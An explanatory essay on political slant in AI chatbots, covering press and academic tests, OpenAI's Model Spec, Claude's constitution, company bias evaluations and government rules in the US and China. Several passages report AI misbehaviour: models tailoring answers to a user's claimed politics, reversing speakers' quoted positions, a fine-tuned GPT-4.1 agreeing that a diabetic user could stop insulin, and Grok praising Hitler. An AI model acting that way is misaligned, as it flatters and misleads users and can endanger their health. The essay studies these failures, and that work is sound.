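In June 2026, The Washington Post put the same kind of question to newer models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). It asked for answers of no more than 30 words and sorted them by hand according to whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides in the other 93%.

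Thirty words leave little room to present a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test under different conditions. The first row of the table gives the Post's own figures.

| Left-leaning arguments only | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | 80% | 43% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
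| Without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row leaves out questions such as whether the US should conquer territory for its resources, because few Republicans hold the position that counted as right-leaning. This correction is fair, and the table shows how much a headline figure depends on the set-up. But the correction doesn't remove the slant. Under a stricter standard, which also counted a preference for one side in answers that mentioned both, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers in the last row still leaned left to some degree, as did 29% of Claude's.

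A model's slant score also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. This share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. A single slant score is therefore a poor guide to the answers a particular user will get.

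### Why slant is not proof of error

In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 said that the Supreme Court should overturn *Citizens United*, its 2010 decision on corporate spending in elections. The answer takes a side, but a grader couldn't mark it false, because it is a recommendation. Hall told the Post that with most political questions, "You have to take the facts, and then you have to add your values". If so, critics may be right that an answer's values are slanted even if they haven't found a factual mistake.

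Conversely, readers may see an accurate answer about climate change as slanted because one party disputes it, or see false balance as neutral. The political centre also varies by country. Support for single-payer healthcare counts as left-leaning in the Post's test, but many conservatives in other rich countries accept public healthcare. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) placed popular chatbots in the centre or left of centre on a Danish election test, which has a different centre from an American one.

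Perceived slant is still worth measuring because it can reveal that a model recommends one side's policies on questions of value, which is a problem if its developer has promised neutrality. But to show that a model made an error, a grader has to identify a false or unsupported claim.

*Fair or Framed?* found a kind of slant that does involve plain errors. Yoo and Shin gave models ten short interviews about a political topic and asked them to write news articles that quoted people accurately. All seven models reversed the speaker's position in 33–38% of quotations. A grader can find these failures of faithfulness by checking the quotations against the interviews.

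### What else could go wrong?

The worry that everyone who consults one model will get the same medical recommendation applies to other contested questions. If 100 advisers each make mistakes on a different 10% of questions, asking a second adviser will often reveal the first one's mistake, whereas a single model will usually repeat its mistake when asked again.

The idea that models make the public's opinions more alike remains a conjecture. It assumes that models resemble one another, and researchers have found some similarity. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 social groups. The models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings. But they best matched people from the American South with less formal education. That is hard to reconcile with a general left-wing slant,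 yet Fulay and colleagues had found that two of the same models lean left. Models tested on medical dilemmas also differed from one another about as much as physicians did.

Minority views that later prove right are also at risk in principle. An answer key from 1980 would have marked "Bacteria cause most stomach ulcers" as false. A reward model trained on that key might also have given a low score to "Doctors should test ulcer patients for infection", which would have made the chatbot less likely to suggest the research that proved the key wrong. No study has shown this happening to a real discovery. The nearest evidence comes from *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), which repeatedly trained models partly on model-written tweets. A moderate left-wing lean in the human tweets grew stronger, a moderate right-wing lean reversed, and extreme leans in either direction weakened. Training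 models on their own output can therefore change the mix of views, though not always towards the majority.

A third worry is that training teaches a model to omit a view instead of weighing it. A reward model scores only the text, so a chatbot can earn the reward by no longer stating a penalised conclusion, even if the conclusion still affects which arguments it puts first. GPT-5.5's answers are consistent with this, since most presented both sides but still favoured one. These answers don't show that training caused the pattern, or that the model was concealing anything.

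### The case for labelling falsehoods

Developers still have reason to treat some claims as false rather than as opinions. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 100 answers about food safety that contained pseudoscience. They scored how firmly the model pushed back when users described dangerous delusions, and the score fell from 0.74 to 0.10. When a user with type 1 diabetes had stopped taking insulin and blamed "blocked chakras", the model agreed. Training on false claims generalizes in the same way as training on contested ones, so a developer who leaves health myths in the training data may get a model that endorses other myths.

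Some political questions also have factual answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. One story blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. According to the headline, the chatbots did "surprisingly well". Running the test required first labelling the stories false.

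Dropping factual labels wouldn't make training neutral either, because RLHF would still reward whatever raters like. Fulay and colleagues tested three reward models trained only on human preferences, and all three favoured the left-leaning statements. Raters also tend to prefer replies that agree with them, which Törnberg and Schimmel suggest is one reason models adapt to the user's politics. Most raters can be wrong about a factual question, such as one about chewing gum, and a factual label is one of the few things in training that can counteract their preferences.

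It is better to label only the factual claims in each answer. A developer can mark "pigs cannot feel pain" as false without labeling either "eating meat is wrong" or "eating meat is fine" as true or false. After training, testing the model on paired statements about fur and hunting would show whether the label had affected its moral judgments anyway.

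## What rules have developers and governments set for contested questions?

A developer who labels only the factual claims in an answer still has to decide which claims are factual and how the model should handle the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their decisions in long documents that also guide training. The US government has written a much shorter set of rules for the models it buys.

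### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the version of October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave different instructions for different kinds of question:

- On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should rely on evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.
- On a matter of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it should chat and respect the user's preference.
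- On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance.
- On fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, it should clearly state that they are wrong.

The last rule avoids treating slavery as an open question, but it requires someone to decide what counts as a fundamental right and who has such rights. People who think animals have them would put factory farming in the same category. OpenAI acknowledged that its rule may leave the model neutral on things some people consider morally wrong.

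When a topic has several significant views, the model should give them attention in proportion to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". The rule doesn't settle how much attention a view should get when its acceptance and its evidence differ. In the mid-1980s, for example, the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers had good evidence but few supporters.

One of OpenAI's examples deliberately departs from the factual rule. If a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the approved reply is that some people believe in her and some don't, because a child might be listening. HalluScore's annotators would have had to mark this reply as a hallucination.

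Under the 2025 rules on underspecified questions, the model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. This resembles the comparison in the section on clarifying questions. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that there are other Rochesters. If someone sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, it should ask for the name of the drug rather than guess "ibuprofen" or refuse to answer.

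OpenAI also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This rules out accuracy scoring, which treats a wrong answer and no answer alike. But the ranking doesn't determine how confident a model should be before answering. If a right answer scores 1 and no answer scores 0, penalties of 0.1 and 9 for a wrong answer both fit the ranking, but the model should answer above 9% confidence under the first and above 90% under the second.

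### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI reorganised the Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the reason is that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The old rules on objectivity, clarification and uncertainty were in a chapter called "Seek the truth together". 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the new text with the August version, reports that this heading is gone.

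Objectivity remains a strong default in OpenAI's Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. A model that moves to the right because the user claims to be a conservative Republican, as the models Törnberg and Schimmel tested did, is therefore breaking OpenAI's rules. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had explained that requiring an explicit request keeps any change of factual stance visible.

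*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that under the updated spec, a model given an ambiguous request should cover all the likely meanings if it can, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative. The spec also now covers requests that conflict with the user's history. In one example, a user who once asked for help resisting impulsive dessert orders now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, because both ordering the cake at once and refusing would violate the spec.

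Being truthful about uncertainty is now part of the value of honesty and transparency. An earlier update, in August 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. That update applies to the question about Moses and the ark, which has a false premise.

Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar in philosophy to the old one. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Some of the older examples have the same fault. Few people need guidance on "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?", but guidance on where euthanasia stops and human rights begin would be useful.

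OpenAI decides what goes into the document. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from across the company approve the final text. Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that the company has also asked the public where they disagree with it. OpenAI wants models to follow instructions rather than their own idea of what is good for society, because otherwise the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That worry is reasonable, but OpenAI already makes narrower moral judgments when it lists some moral questions as closed, which is better than staying neutral about slavery.

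### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. But the two documents recommend similar behaviour on contested questions.

Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides of deep disagreements. By default, Claude should offer balanced information, use neutral words and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. It should also be able to make the strongest case for a position in terms its supporters would recognise. The constitution says that these rules do not justify "false balance".

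The reticence applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally state the answer plainly, even if some people won't like it. This standard is close to the definition of a contested question used here and has the same weakness, because someone has to judge who is reasonable and informed. Most white residents of Charleston in 1850, for example, would have considered themselves reasonable and informed about slavery.

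Claude's honesty rules are stricter than the Spec's. Claude should basically never lie, and that includes white lies. Its confidence should follow the evidence even when that conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. A model that follows this rule shouldn't answer "yes" on moderate drinking just because a public agency does, though a one-sided answer key would reward it for doing so.

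Anthropic leaves the metaethical questions open. It uses words like "good" in their ordinary sense, with whatever status the correct theory of ethics gives them, and allows that ethics may turn out to be culturally contingent, expressive or confused. So a realist and an expressivist could both accept the document. For practical purposes, Anthropic relies on basic norms that most people share, such as opposition to murder and torture, so agreement is again the test of what is settled.

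### Google, Meta and xAI

Other developers have published less. Under Google's guidelines, its Gemini app should give several points of view on political and other topics without a consensus, unless the user asks for one perspective. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted a model that could present both sides of a contentious issue, and acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left. Meta's aim is a goal rather than a rule, because it includes no criterion for deciding which issues have two sides worth presenting.

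xAI publishes the instructions that it gives its chatbot Grok before each conversation. In July 2025, these told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok posted praise of Hitler on X, and xAI removed the line. The company blamed a different set of old instructions that an update had brought back, so the line may not have been the cause. But the episode illustrates how exposed a short rule is. "Well substantiated" is a good standard for a factual claim, and it gives no guidance on a moral one.

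### The meat question under two sets of rules

The table applies the Spec's 2025 examples and Claude's constitution to a conversation about eating meat.

| User's request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| "Is eating meat wrong?" | Describe the main views and take no side | Much the same |
| "But what do you think?" | May reply that it has no opinions | May decline, while acknowledging that it has a view |
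| "You have to pick a side" | May toss an imaginary coin | May decline again |
| "Write the case against meat" | Write it | Write it |
| "Pigs can't feel pain, so it's fine" | Correct the claim about pigs | Correct the claim about pigs |

The answers differ most in the second row. OpenAI's approved reply to a question about affirmative action begins "I don't have any opinions on that". Whether this is true depends on what counts as an opinion. Chandak and colleagues found that models rarely varied their recommendations on medical dilemmas, even when physicians were divided. A model that consistently chose one side of the meat question would have something close to an opinion, so denying that it had one would mislead the user. Anthropic's approach avoids that problem, but a user who knows that Claude has a view may look for hints of it in a balanced answer.

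Business customers of either company can change the default in the first row. Under the Spec, a vegan recipe app could instruct the model to argue against eating meat, and users might not know about the instruction. Anthropic also lets customers adjust the default within limits. The neutrality both companies describe therefore applies more to their own chatbots than to products that others build on their models.

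### How the companies test themselves

OpenAI described its test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025). The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from a charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. A version of GPT-5 grades each response from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
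- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower (better) than their predecessors o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107). Charged liberal prompts pulled the models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote didn't score zero.

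OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. But most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1% were political, up to one in a hundred of those could show signs of bias under the same estimate. The Washington Post's 2026 test, which required very short answers, found one-sided arguments far more often in a newer OpenAI model.

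Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) tests for bias with pairs of requests. One might ask for an essay on why the Democratic approach to healthcare is better, and the other for the same essay about the Republican approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses to 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, checking whether the model being tested had engaged with both requests equally well.

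| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The test measures whether a model helps both sides equally, not whether its answers are accurate, so a model that wrote equally polished essays for and against human-caused warming would do very well. VAL-Bench rewards nearly the opposite. A model that argues well for whichever side the user names counts as even-handed on Anthropic's test but inconsistent on VAL-Bench. Both tests can be useful, but neither measures bias in general.

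Both companies used one of their own models as the grader. If training has given the grader a slant, it may mark answers with the same slant as neutral. Anthropic checked for this by regrading with other models, and found that GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgements, compared with 85% agreement between human graders. This shows that the grading is repeatable, but the models could still share a slant, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text. A better check would use human graders from rival parties and report their verdicts separately.

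In March 2026, OpenAI added Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that covers as much of the Spec as possible. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time but notes that part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. An answer that followed the Spec when OpenAI trained the model can therefore count as an error after a revision.

### What the US government will buy

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it is a nonpartisan tool and doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological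 dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

One of the order's examples of a failure is a model that would not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's 2025 Spec includes almost the same case, and the approved answer to whether misgendering would be acceptable is "Yes".

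The first condition would be uncontroversial in any of the companies' documents. The second is less even-handed than its name suggests, because it singles out one side's ideology. The order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to. Researchers can test whether employers treat identical job applications differently depending on the applicant's apparent race. A model that accurately reported such findings would satisfy the first condition, but a hostile official might think it violated the second.

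In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-26-04, which has vendors show compliance mainly through documents. At a minimum, agencies must obtain an acceptable use policy, a description of the model or system, resources for users and a way to report bad outputs. They can ask for more, such as details of training and the results of bias tests, but should avoid demanding the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The memo sets no pass mark for neutrality. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. That month, the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, proposed a contract clause that would bind vendors to both principles.

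This emphasis on disclosure makes the rules milder than the order's title suggests. A vendor can provide its published specification and test results, and the rules allow value judgements that users can readily see. But vague standards still give officials a lot of discretion, and under the order a vendor that loses a contract for non-compliance can be charged the cost of removing its model.

### Is the government defining error?

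Critics argue that a government that rewards "truthful" models will end up deciding what is true. Senator Ed Markey wrote to technology companies in July 2025 that the order gave them a financial reason to avoid output that would upset the administration. The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty to be careful about what it buys. Any buyer has to specify what it wants. An agency that needs summaries of tax law, for example, must define what makes a summary wrong, which is not usually considered censorship.

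The reply works well if vendors can supply a separate federal version, for example by changing the model's instructions, but less well if they change the training of a model that everyone uses. The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in 2013, when it ruled that the government could decide which anti-AIDS programmes to fund but couldn't require American groups to adopt a policy against prostitution to get the money.

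In China, for example, the government directly sets which answers are acceptable. Since 2023, providers of public chatbots have had to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard called for a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%. These rules apply to Chinese developers whether or not they sell to the state.

The American rules would come closer to this if officials used the government's own positions as the answer key. The White House website, for example, presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of Covid-19. An answer that called the question unresolved would meet the "truth-seeking" condition, but a procurement official who graded against that page would mark it wrong.
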